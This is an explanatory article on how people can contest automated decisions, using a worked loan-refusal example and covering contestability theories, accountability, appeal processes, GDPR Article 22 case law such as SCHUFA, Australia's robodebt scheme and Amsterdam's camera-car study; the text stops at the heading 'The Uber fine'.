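# Contesting and appealing automated decisions, and showing people how uncertain those decisions are

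## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that people use to make those decisions. Banks use it to assess loan applications, employers to screen CVs, public agencies to assess benefit claims, and social media companies to moderate posts and accounts. These systems make mistakes. People have long been able to challenge the rulings of courts and officials through appeals and complaints, and lawmakers and researchers are now working out how people might also challenge decisions that rely on these systems.

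Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model, a program trained on the records of earlier borrowers, gives a probability of 0.58 that she will repay. The bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.60, so it refuses her. She is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The bank is the *decision-maker*, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions.

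### From a score to a refusal

The bank would like to know whether she would repay, and nobody can observe that on the day she applies. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out the steps between that unknown fact and a decision. Write $y$ for the truth: 1 if she would repay, 0 if she would not. Write $p(x)$ for the real probability that a person with her features $x$ (income, debts, age and so on) repays. The bank has neither. It has a model's estimate of that probability, $\hat{p}$, and a record of her features, $\tilde{x}$, which may contain errors. It compares the estimate with a *cut-off*, $\tau$:

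approve if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, and refuse otherwise.

The left side comes from the model. The right side is the bank's own choice, and Freiesleben and colleagues treat it as an ethical one, because it settles how many bad loans the bank will risk and how many good customers it will turn away. Some arithmetic makes the choice concrete. If the bank earns 1 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $L$ on a default, it expects to gain $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. A cut-off of 0.60 therefore fits a bank that loses 1.5 for every 1 it might have earned. (Most real lenders stand to lose far more than that on a default and would set the bar higher; 0.60 keeps the sums easy.)

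If the 0.58 is accurate, 58 of every 100 applicants like this one would have repaid, yet the bank turns away all 100. It is mistaken about most of them even though it has applied its rule correctly. "The decision was wrong" can therefore mean two things, which Freiesleben and colleagues name separately. A decision is *normatively* incorrect if it fails to match the truth, as it would if the bank refused her and she would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if it fails to match what her real features warrant at the bank's own cut-off. This would happen if, say, her real probability was 0.63 but a poor model or an error in the file led the bank to estimate 0.58. Nobody can directly check whether a refusal was normatively incorrect, because the loan that would test it is never made.

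### When a person uses the score

Nobody at the bank looked at this application. A bank can also give the 0.58 to a loan officer, who reads it with the rest of the file and decides. In its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Some legal rights depend on whether a decision is solely automated.

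Organisations do not always know whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and the legal publisher Chambers quotes its finding that many of those with automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", apparently without realising it. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the same report lists a lack of effective human oversight among the main findings. In May 2026 the ICO's draft impact assessment again noted that organisations were inconsistent in how they put meaningful human involvement into practice. Some lenders advertise full automation. Upstart, an American lending company, states that more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its part. That figure covers only loans made, so it does not show how many refusals a person saw.

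A loan refusal is harder to challenge in one respect when an officer makes the decision using an automated score. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the applicant would then have to understand both the score and how the officer used it, since an officer can misuse a sound score or, with care, make up for a bad one. They set such cases aside and assume full automation, which they admit is unrealistic in some fields. Their conclusions therefore apply less well to the many real applicants whose cases an officer reviews.

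### Contesting, recourse and explanation

Contesting the refusal means telling the bank that it got this decision wrong and should reverse it. A decision process has *contestability* if people can challenge its decisions and have them changed. An *appeal* is a formal request to review one decision and possibly reverse it. In *human review*, a person with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it.

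The person who reviews a contested decision may work inside or outside the organisation that made it. In 2019 the Australian government proposed an ethics framework for AI that included contestability among its principles. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on the subject. Most submitters had in mind the channels that already exist for human decisions: internal review, or external review by an ombudsman, regulator, tribunal or court. Some insisted on a human reviewer, and two academics wanted one even where a person had made the original decision with a system's help. National Australia Bank warned that a person who remakes the decision may introduce bias and reach a result that nobody could reproduce.

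In this literature, *recourse* means advice on what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision next time, whereas in law it means righting a wrong. The advice is usually a *counterfactual explanation*, which states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have got the loan if her income had been 5,000 dollars higher. Someone who follows such advice accepts that the refusal was correct. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, good recourse changes both the decision and the underlying truth, so that the applicant gets the loan and also repays it. Someone who contests the refusal holds that she would have repaid the loan anyway, so only the decision needs to change.

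Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative, whereas contesting is adversarial. A bank that fears liability may prefer to keep its errors hidden. Recourse and contesting also tend to require different information. Recourse has to concern features a person can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features she can't, such as race or age. Occasionally the same explanation serves both purposes. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been below a third of her income, and they already were. She now knows that her file is wrong. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant in this position and note that, because such errors tend to be random, nothing ensures that the bank will send an explanation that reveals them.

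An *explanation* gives the reasons for a decision, but a person who receives one may still be unable to contest the decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She still cannot verify that the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether a correction would change the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart concludes that even a perfect explanation can leave a person with no ability to contest a decision, and that most current frameworks produce this result.

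Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, put more weight on explanation, arguing that a challenge without one is arbitrary. This is compatible with Stewart's point, since an explanation can be necessary without being enough. Huang and Grote ask only for information, which need not be an explanation. An applicant who learns that the model was very uncertain about her can use that to argue against the refusal, even if nobody has explained it.

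### The narrow and the broad view

Researchers disagree about how much of a system people should be able to contest. Huang and Grote take a narrow view, in which a decision is contestable when its subject receives information on which she can base a demand that the decision-maker revoke it. "Revoke" here also covers correcting the decision, reconsidering it or running it again. The information must be good enough to trigger a review, but it need not be good enough to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also take a narrow view, since they consider only the reversal of individual decisions, but they look for evidence good enough to overturn the decision. An applicant who shows a serious possibility of error gets a review, but the decision may not change.

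The broad view comes mainly from design researchers. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) call a system contestable when it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. Their framework covers requests for human review, quality checks during development, tools that outsiders can use to scrutinise the system, and oversight by third parties. Moreira and colleagues take a nearly as broad view, in which the people affected should be able to influence immediate outcomes or the way the system will decide in future. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) finds three readings in the literature. Some writers, among whom it places Lyons and colleagues, look at challenges after a decision. Others, such as Marco Almada, also want people to be able to dispute design choices before a system does any harm.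 Alfrink and colleagues combine the two across the whole life of the system.

In the loan case, the narrow view lets the applicant dispute her score of 0.58. On the broad view, she or a consumer group acting for many people like her can also dispute the 0.60 cutoff, the data the bank trained its model on, and the decision to use a model at all.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out the cut-off. They grant that people can challenge it on ethical grounds, but most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation the applicant's strongest argument rests on the bank's own commitments. If the bank means to lend to people above 0.60, it has to concede when she shows that she is one of them. Huang and Grote's reason is that experts with test data are needed to judge whether a model is fit to use on a whole population, and the developers and the decision-maker are responsible for answering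 that question. A layperson can, with help, dispute a single refusal if she has the right facts.

The argument for the broad view is that some faults do not show up in a single file. Several of the Australian submitters made this point about discrimination, which a refused person can rarely detect from her own case, and a forum run by the consultancy KPMG objected to leaving victims with the whole burden of challenging decisions. The narrow definition is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a particular refusal letter contains enough to support a demand. But a bank could satisfy that definition completely and correct every faulty score that came to light, while keeping a cut-off that nobody outside the bank had been able to question.

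### Accountability

A bank can reverse a decision without being held accountable for it. The usual definition of *accountability* in this field comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was writing in 2007 about the institutions of the European Union. Under the definition in his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor is accountable if it must explain what it did to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, and show that it was justified. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then suffer consequences. For Bovens, the mere possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Transparency is not enough either, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it.

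*Accountability Capture* (2025) applies this model to the records organisations keep about their algorithmic systems. It treats record-keeping as supporting accountability when it helps someone give an account to a forum. By that measure, a figure of 0.58 in the bank's logs does little for the applicant until someone with standing can ask about it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) suggests that she might have standing herself, because harm through blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. She could then demand an explanation if the bank was at fault, but she could not fine it. Bovens allows for this, because the consequences can come from someone other than the person asking. An ombudsman who exposes bad administration, for example, often has no power to punish it, and leaves that to a parliament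 that can put pressure on a minister. An appeal could similarly take her complaint to someone with the power to penalise the bank, or it could end at the bank's own complaints desk with only her file corrected.

Bovens's definition of accountability also excludes part of what the broad view counts as contestability, because it covers only past conduct. He classes consultation beforehand as participation, which may make a policy more legitimate but lacks justification, judgement and consequences. Arguing with a bank about the design of its model before launch would count as participation, however useful it was. For decisions already made, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes contestability as the mechanism for holding someone responsible when a decision falls short of the applicable standards. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University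 went further in their submission to the government, arguing that contestability matters only to the extent that it contributes to accountability.

### Visible uncertainty

Suppose a second applicant scores 0.05. The bank refuses him too, and if its letters give reasons without a score or a cut-off, as in Stewart's example, the two letters can be identical. But if the scores are accurate, 58 in 100 people like her would have repaid, compared with 5 in 100 people like him. A small correction to her file could raise her score to the cut-off, while he would need a wholly different file. *Visible uncertainty* is information, shown to the people concerned, about how likely a decision is to be wrong or how easily it could have gone the other way. The distance between her 0.58 and the 0.60 cut-off is a crude version of this information, and the bank already has it. That distance leaves out how far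 off the 0.58 itself might be, which takes separate methods to measure.

Her case raises two questions. If she appeals, does the bank have to justify what it did to someone with the power to do something about it? And would she have been better able to decide whether to appeal, and to win, if the letter had included the 0.58, the 0.60 and some indication of how uncertain the first number was?

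## How can an appeal hold a decision-maker to account?

Suppose the bank's model scored the applicant at 0.58 because her file still lists a car loan that she paid off last year. Without that error, she would have scored 0.64 and the bank would have lent. To get the decision corrected, she needs a process with several steps, not just an address for complaints. Lyons and colleagues found a rough order of steps in the Australian submissions: a person learns about the decision and that she can contest it, receives an explanation, finds a way to ask for a review, and gets a new decision, which she may be able to contest in turn. Stewart sorts the ways this process breaks down into five "contestation failures". Together, the two accounts describe a chain with seven links: notice, reasons, evidence, a forum, a standard, a remedy and a change to the system.

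### The chain, link by link

This applicant at least received a letter. A bank that uses a similar score to choose whom to invite to apply for a credit card never writes to the people it leaves out, so they can't contest the decision. When an American government body makes the decision, notice is a constitutional matter. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that people must have notice and "an opportunity to present their objections". Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, of states that used algorithms without telling people about the decision or how to appeal it. If this applicant's letter doesn't mention the right to object, the applicant will probably treat the refusal as final and borrow elsewhere at a worse rate.

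Stewart's list begins after the applicant learns that the bank has refused her. Under *opacity*, she doesn't know why, so she has no particular reason to check her debts. A duty to explain deals with this. Under *explanation without evidence*, the bank cites her high debt-to-income ratio. She may suspect the car loan but can't see whether it is in the file. In the successful legal cases that Stewart studied, evidence had let people check their data, compare their treatment with other people's, or test the system with altered inputs. This applicant would need only a copy of her record, while someone who suspected age discrimination would need the comparison or the test.

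The loan applicant also needs somewhere to take her evidence. Stewart's example of *evidence without forum* is a platform that removes a post and supplies a timestamp but offers no appeal. Similarly, the applicant could have a receipt for the car loan, but nobody would have to read it. The proposed remedy is a mandatory route of appeal.

A forum can still fail her if the reviewer has no rule to apply. In a *forum without standards*, a complaints officer can look at the receipt, agree that the debt is gone, and keep the refusal because the bank would rather not lend. If the bank has published a rule to approve anyone whose corrected score is above 0.60, the officer has to approve her or explain why not. Stewart therefore proposes published standards and a system of precedents. Lyons and colleagues say somebody would first have to settle whether the reviewer checks only the input data, also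 checks how the model works, or makes an entirely new decision, and whether a reviewer who decides afresh may rely on what the model used. A clear standard can also go against the person. In six of the lawsuits Stewart collected, people suing online platforms had full access to evidence about the algorithms and lost anyway, because American law gave the platforms immunity.

*Standards without remedies* covers successful challenges that correct nothing, as when a bureau admits an error but doesn't correct its record. The bank might approve the loan while the credit bureau that supplied the data kept listing the old debt, so the next lender would refuse her. Stewart wants correction to be mandatory, and many of the Australian submitters asked for redress through a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the decision's effects.

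Stewart treats a change to the system as part of the remedy, but it is worth treating separately, because a bank can easily correct one person's case without changing the system. Suppose the car loan stayed on file because the bank's software never closes a loan that the borrower repays early. Everyone who repaid early would then still appear to owe money. The bank could correct her file and lend her the money without fixing the software, and the other applicants would never learn why the bank turned them down.

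A decision can be reversed even when one stage of a challenge fails, although Stewart says a failure at any stage blocks the challenge. A branch manager could approve a refused loan as a favour, with no reasons, evidence or standard. In one of Stewart's own cases, California reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry, although the people affected never got access to the evidence. But a favour doesn't make the bank accountable in Bovens's sense, because nobody has made it justify the refusal.

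### Why reasons get most of the attention

Stewart argues that research and regulation focus on opacity and give the other four failures far less attention. The paper gives several reasons. Explanation gives computer scientists well-defined technical problems, whereas access to evidence requires new institutions. Organisations find a fixed disclosure convenient because it needs no infrastructure. Lawmakers have a concept of explanation but not of access that lets people test a system. Explanation can also be mistaken for accountability when it provides none.

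The support for this is mostly Stewart's reading of European data protection law, American credit law, platform appeals, audit rules and anti-discrimination statutes. Stewart finds that none of them lets a refused person test the decision before going to court. Lyons and colleagues noticed a similar gap in 2021. With only one exception they could name, research on explainable AI had not designed explanations to help people contest decisions. Neither Stewart nor Lyons and colleagues counted publications, so "heavily" is a judgement, though a plausible one.

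Stewart also reports figures from 168 legal cases between 2012 and 2025. Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in about three-quarters of them, and opacity in 7%. Stewart acknowledges that these figures can't show which failure is most common, because people who never learn why a bank refused them are unlikely to sue. Among resolved cases, people with at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Access may not fully explain this difference, since lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain the evidence and to win. Also, a single researcher coded every case. The argument doesn't really depend on these figures, though, because an applicant who knows the reason for a decision but can't check it still can't contest it effectively.

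### Rules, forums and complainants

Lawmakers and organisations can build the same chain in very different ways. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that recent American proposals concentrated on governing whole systems in advance. They want an individual right to contest in addition, based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They place the possible forms of such a right on two axes, whose definitions *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reproduces. A contestation *rule* fixes details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance. A contestation *standard* "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. (This is a different sense of "standard" from the test a reviewer applies.) On the other axis, a *procedural* right provides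 only a process, while a *substantive* one also names grounds on which a challenge can rest. The loan case, with invented details, fills in the four combinations:

| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must accept complaints for 60 days and answer each within 30 | The same deadlines apply, and applicants have a right to a decision based on accurate records |
| Standard | Applicants may contest a refusal | Applicants may contest a refusal based on inaccurate records, and the bank works out how |

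A bank with purely procedural duties can meet every deadline and still reject every complaint. If the law sets only an open standard, the bank designs the process for complaints against itself. European data protection law leaves open how organisations should carry out the review, and Lyons and colleagues quote Kaminski's doubt that a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process. But an open standard doesn't tie the regulator to deadlines and forms that suited an older kind of system. For a complaint about a paid-off debt, combining fixed deadlines with a named ground looks best, because the facts are simple and the applicant has little bargaining power. Such grounds are harder to write for a complaint about how the bank designed its model.

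Many of the Australian submitters had a sequence of forums in mind, so they were less divided over where appeals should be heard than one might expect. For decisions by public bodies, the Law Council of Australia proposed internal review, then an independent regulator, then the courts. For companies, it proposed internal dispute resolution followed by a regulator. Lyons and colleagues report a practical argument for starting with internal review, which is that the organisation that made the decision is usually best placed to reverse it. Adobe warned that even internal review could burden small businesses. The Australian Library and Information Association held that accountability needs an independent third party, and others noted that courts are expensive and depend on overworked legal aid. In the loan case, the bank's complaints staff could delete the old debt in an afternoon. The outside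 body matters when they refuse, or when the complaint is about the bank's own conduct, because otherwise the bank is accountable only to itself.

The Law Council added that there can be "no proper form of contestability without enforceability". Independence doesn't guarantee enforceability. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not complied with fines under European data protection law. The company has no establishment or assets in the European Union for regulators to reach.

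Appeal rules also determine who may complain. Several submitters to the Australian consultation wanted to allow class actions, in which many people sue together. They reasoned that an algorithm tends to affect people as members of a group, and that one person can rarely afford a court case. Some would also let lawyers, government or other groups act on a person's behalf. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in future should also be able to contest it. A borrower who had repaid a loan early, for example, could then challenge the bank's software before applying for another.

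### Contestable design and the Amsterdam camera cars

Alfrink and colleagues want systems to be open to dispute from the design stage onwards. Their 2022 framework, based on a systematic review of the literature, lists five features and six practices meant to make that possible.

The five features belong to the system. *Built-in safeguards* limit what it can do alone. For example, an outside organisation could run a second model, and a person would review any applicant for whom the two models gave different results. *Interactive control* lets staff override a score, or lets the applicant supply missing context such as the receipt for her car loan. *Explanations* should cover both how the model reached the decision and why the bank considers it a good one. They depend on logs of the inputs, the rules and the state of the model at the time. *Requests for human review* have to reach someone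 who can draw on more information than the system supplied. *Tools for scrutiny*, mainly documentation, let outsiders examine the whole system.

The people who build and run the system are responsible for the practices. Before development, they assess likely harms and decide who will be able to contest what. During design, they debate with affected people how the data should represent them. The framework calls this approach "agonistic", after a political theory that treats conflict as a legitimate part of democracy. They check quality before launch, and afterward they treat corrections and appeals as evidence about the whole process. They also teach staff and users what the system can and cannot do, and they accept oversight by third parties.

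*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) applied this framework to an imagined public service in Amsterdam, because nobody had validated it and most of the literature behind it was theoretical. The city already uses cars with cameras to enforce parking rules. Software reads each number plate and checks it against a national register. If the driver does not pay within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. A motorist who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal through a website that displays the photographs. For an individual fine, this process of review and appeal is fairly complete.

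The researchers made a two-minute film about a camera car used to find rubbish. In the film, people feel watched and use public space less, the system mistakes other objects for rubbish, and the ageing model sends collectors to the wrong places as the city changes. Residents then read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. In response, the city labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images before anyone acts on them, and updates the model regularly.

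Between May and September 2022, the team showed the film to 17 civil servants who work with AI, ten of them from urban innovation and research. The civil servants named 13 obstacles. No residents took part and nobody built the car, so these obstacles are what officials expect to go wrong.

Five of these concern residents:

- Many lack the knowledge to contest. Some believed that the parking cars recorded the likenesses of people in the street.
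- They need a human contact at the city who can pass questions about algorithms to the right staff.
- Their reports seldom reach developers. The city's system for logging faults accepted reports from its own staff but not yet from the public.
- Some residents report problems far more readily than others, which the officials called "reporting inequality".
- Those who join consultations are often the usual, well-resourced few.

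Another three problems concern democratic control. Elected politicians should debate the use of an algorithm, but those who commission one often know too little to do so. Many oversight bodies respond only to incidents and cannot investigate a system on their own initiative. Formal appeals cost money, are handled largely on paper and make people feel like offenders.

The remaining five are within the administration: fragmented departments, weak monitoring and record-keeping once a pilot ends, staff who don't understand the systems, contracts with suppliers, and a shortage of money and time. Contracts typically run for three years, and the city cannot add a new transparency requirement until the next tender. One official compared the shortage of resources to the situation with freedom-of-information requests, where staff were two years behind.

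Alfrink and colleagues used these accounts to build a model with five "contestability loops". Residents can appeal decisions, take part in developing systems, and take part in making policy. Developers can monitor appeals in bulk for faults in the software, and policymakers can monitor them for faults in the policy. Amsterdam put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development. It did little systematic monitoring of appeals, although one official remarked that ten similar complaints ought to make the city suspect a fault. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) turned the model into an infographic, which 18 practitioners used in five workshops to sketch ten more contestable systems. The workshops showed that practitioners can design with the loops, but a city would still have to find the staff to run them.

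### The case against relying on individual appeals

For four years Australia ran an automated scheme, known as "robodebt", that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent people debt notices. The law required the government to prove each debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. As Lyons and colleagues recount, some people appealed to the administrative tribunal, which overturned their debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme, but the government continued it anyway. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. The appeals helped some of the people who made them, but thousands of vulnerable people, many of whom never contested their notices, remained under pressure to pay.

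Robodebt is a strong example for critics of individual appeals. The tribunal was independent, had a standard and provided a remedy, but this did not force the government to change the system. An appeals process may even help a faulty system to survive. The AI Now Institute, quoted by Lyons and colleagues, reported that governments had resisted reform by "claiming that standard appeals are enough to correct any errors".

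Appealing also takes time, money and knowledge, and the people with the least of these are often the ones a public system affects most. Amsterdam's officials also saw that complaints could favour affluent neighbourhoods, which report more stray rubbish and so get better service. The real pilot project behind the film tried to correct this by having cars look for rubbish everywhere, but if the city then adjusted the cars in response to complaints, the same neighbourhoods could regain their advantage.

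Suppose the bank's phantom-debt fault hits 500 applicants in a rich district and 500 in a poor one, and 10% of those in the rich district appeal but only 2% of those in the poor one. The bank receives 50 complaints from the rich district and 10 from the poor one. If it reopens files in each district according to the number of complaints, it will treat an equally common fault as five times as serious in the rich district. The difference in complaints does no harm if the bank repairs the software for everybody. Similarly, some of the Amsterdam officials accepted changes prompted by one person's complaint as long as those changes benefited most residents.

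### Collective challenge, feedback and audits

The class action that ended robodebt suggests that one way to hold a decision-maker to account is to let people challenge a system together. Alfrink and colleagues collect several ways to make this easier. Organisations could publish appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position, groups could receive explanations collectively, and third parties could take some of the burden off individuals by representing them.

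Delacroix (2022) argues in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* that practices with ethical and legal weight depend on people continuing to restate conflicting values, and would wither if people lost the drive to call for better ways of doing things. This reason for collective challenge has little to do with any one error. She therefore asks for systems whose outputs people can contest today and in five years' time, and calls the features that would allow this *ensemble contestability*. In *Ensemble Contestability*, the slides of a talk, she describes the aim as encouraging "not just individual but collective contestation over time".

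The danger Delacroix has in mind might arise at the bank if staff, customers and regulators grew so used to the cut-off that after five years nobody remembered 0.60 was a choice. A woman winning her own appeal would not prevent that, but a consumer group that returned every year to dispute whom the bank turns away might. Delacroix's argument is about what people stand to lose, and it leaves a practical difficulty, because somebody has to keep arguing after their own case is over.

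Collective challenges don't guarantee success either. Pi and colleagues examined 43 real disputes over AI, many of them brought or supported by campaign groups, unions or regulators. The challenged organisations denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's ability to contest, justified the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made strategic concessions and delayed. Success was often partial or reversible. The sample consists of well-documented, high-impact cases, so little can be inferred from it about an ordinary loan complaint, which attracts no press. Still, the paper usefully advises campaigners to treat the carrying out of a promised change as a separate stage and to keep up the pressure after an apparent victory.

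A second way to hold a decision-maker to account is to use appeals as feedback on the system, which can start with a single complaint. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) value contestability in government partly because it can uncover systemic errors and improve the system. According to Lawfare, this can also save money in the long run. The bank would record the cause of every successful appeal. If several involved car loans that didn't exist, the bank would trace them to the software fault. It would then have to repair the fault and search its files for everyone else refused because of it, including those who never complained, since the repair alone would protect only future applicants.

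However, appeals are a poor guide to how often a system errs, because hardly anyone appeals against a loan they should not have got. A bank that retrained its model only on successful appeals would correct for wrongful refusals but not for wrongful approvals, and would gradually come to lend too freely.

An audit of the whole system can avoid both this bias and the difference between districts, because the auditor chooses which files to examine. But it can't replace an appeal because, as Stewart points out, an applicant can't overturn her own refusal with an aggregate finding of "3% disparate impact" (a small difference in outcomes between groups). Stewart sees audits and appeals as complements, since one person's evidence can prompt an investigation and an investigation's findings can support individual claims. Kaminski and Urban also want the individual right alongside systemic governance.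 The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who proposes appeals as the only safeguard, but none of these writers does.

The combination works only if the auditor has the power to begin without a complaint, which many of Amsterdam's oversight bodies lacked, and someone has the power to act on the result. In the loan case, an auditor could establish how many early repayers the bank had wrongly refused, and a regulator could order the bank to reopen their files. That might take a year or more, so the applicant with the receipt would still want her own appeal in the meantime.

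## What rights to challenge does the law give?

If the refused applicant lives in the European Union, her main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied there since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this protection to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An applicant in London or California would have different rights, as would an Uber driver or a user of a social network.

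### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The bank's refusal meets these conditions. Nobody looked at the application, and the GDPR's recitals (explanatory notes that guide its interpretation) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

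Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in guidelines they adopted in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice has since agreed. A bank that violates the prohibition is therefore breaking the law even if no applicant complains.

A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An online lender would normally rely on the contract exception. It must then at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The same safeguards apply when the lender relies on consent. A national law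 that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

The right to contest therefore applies when an exception allows the automated decision. If no exception covers the bank, it should not have automated the decision, and the applicant can complain to a regulator or a court. If she won, she would be entitled to a decision by a person, who might also refuse her.

Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must check or when the reviewer must overturn the decision. The bank normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, and up to three if the request is complex. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more, and she can sue for compensation. Many people never make a request. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right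 to human intervention, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Banks often buy credit scores from agencies. In SCHUFA (2023), a lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and for the deletion of entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring itself counted as a decision.

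The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. Any other reading would have left a gap, because the agency claimed not to make the decision and the lender that made it did not have the agency's information.

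If the bank had bought the 0.58 score from an agency and its loan officer hardly ever departed from such scores, the applicant could, on the Court's reading, hold the agency to Article 22 even though the officer signed the refusal. But the Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", so a lender that weighs a score against several other factors can still argue that it falls outside the ruling.

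### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a person may ask to know

Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what that means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK's finances as too weak. The Austrian regulator ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and a federal court found that the agency had not done so. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already provided enough information, so CK went to court again.

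The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

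The Court reasoned that people need this information to express their views and challenge the decision under Article 22. National courts have begun to apply the ruling. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. The ruling does much to reduce what Stewart calls opacity, but it gives people few ways to test the reasons they receive.

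### When does human involvement count?

Under the 2017 guidelines, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. According to Zwenne's (2022) lecture slides from Leiden University, the guidelines do not treat a decision as solely automated if a person examines the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account, but this involvement must not be merely symbolic. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the result.

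In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act.

Regulators have since made the test more specific. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in draft guidance in March 2025 that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the system and must use that authority when a case warrants it. Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, whose requirements apply from 1 January 2027, the test is whether the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

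Someone could pass such a test on paper while agreeing with the system every time. In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner warned that rules for purely automated decisions would not cover "quasi-automation", his name for systems in which people act as a rubber stamp. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) repeats that warning. The SCHUFA ruling partly addresses this problem, because the Court considered how far the score determined the outcome as well as who signed the decision. But that case concerned a score from an outside agency, and it is less clear how its reasoning applies to a bank that builds its own model and employs its own reviewers.

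Australian law lets gig workers challenge an unfair removal whether a person or software made the decision. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a report on an Uber Eats rider whom human employees removed after his customer rating fell below 85%. The workplace tribunal found that they had focused on the rating and had not considered his side, called this "illogical and arbitrary", and ordered the company to take him back. Under Article 22, the company could have argued first that the article did not apply because employees were involved in the decision.

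### The Uber fine

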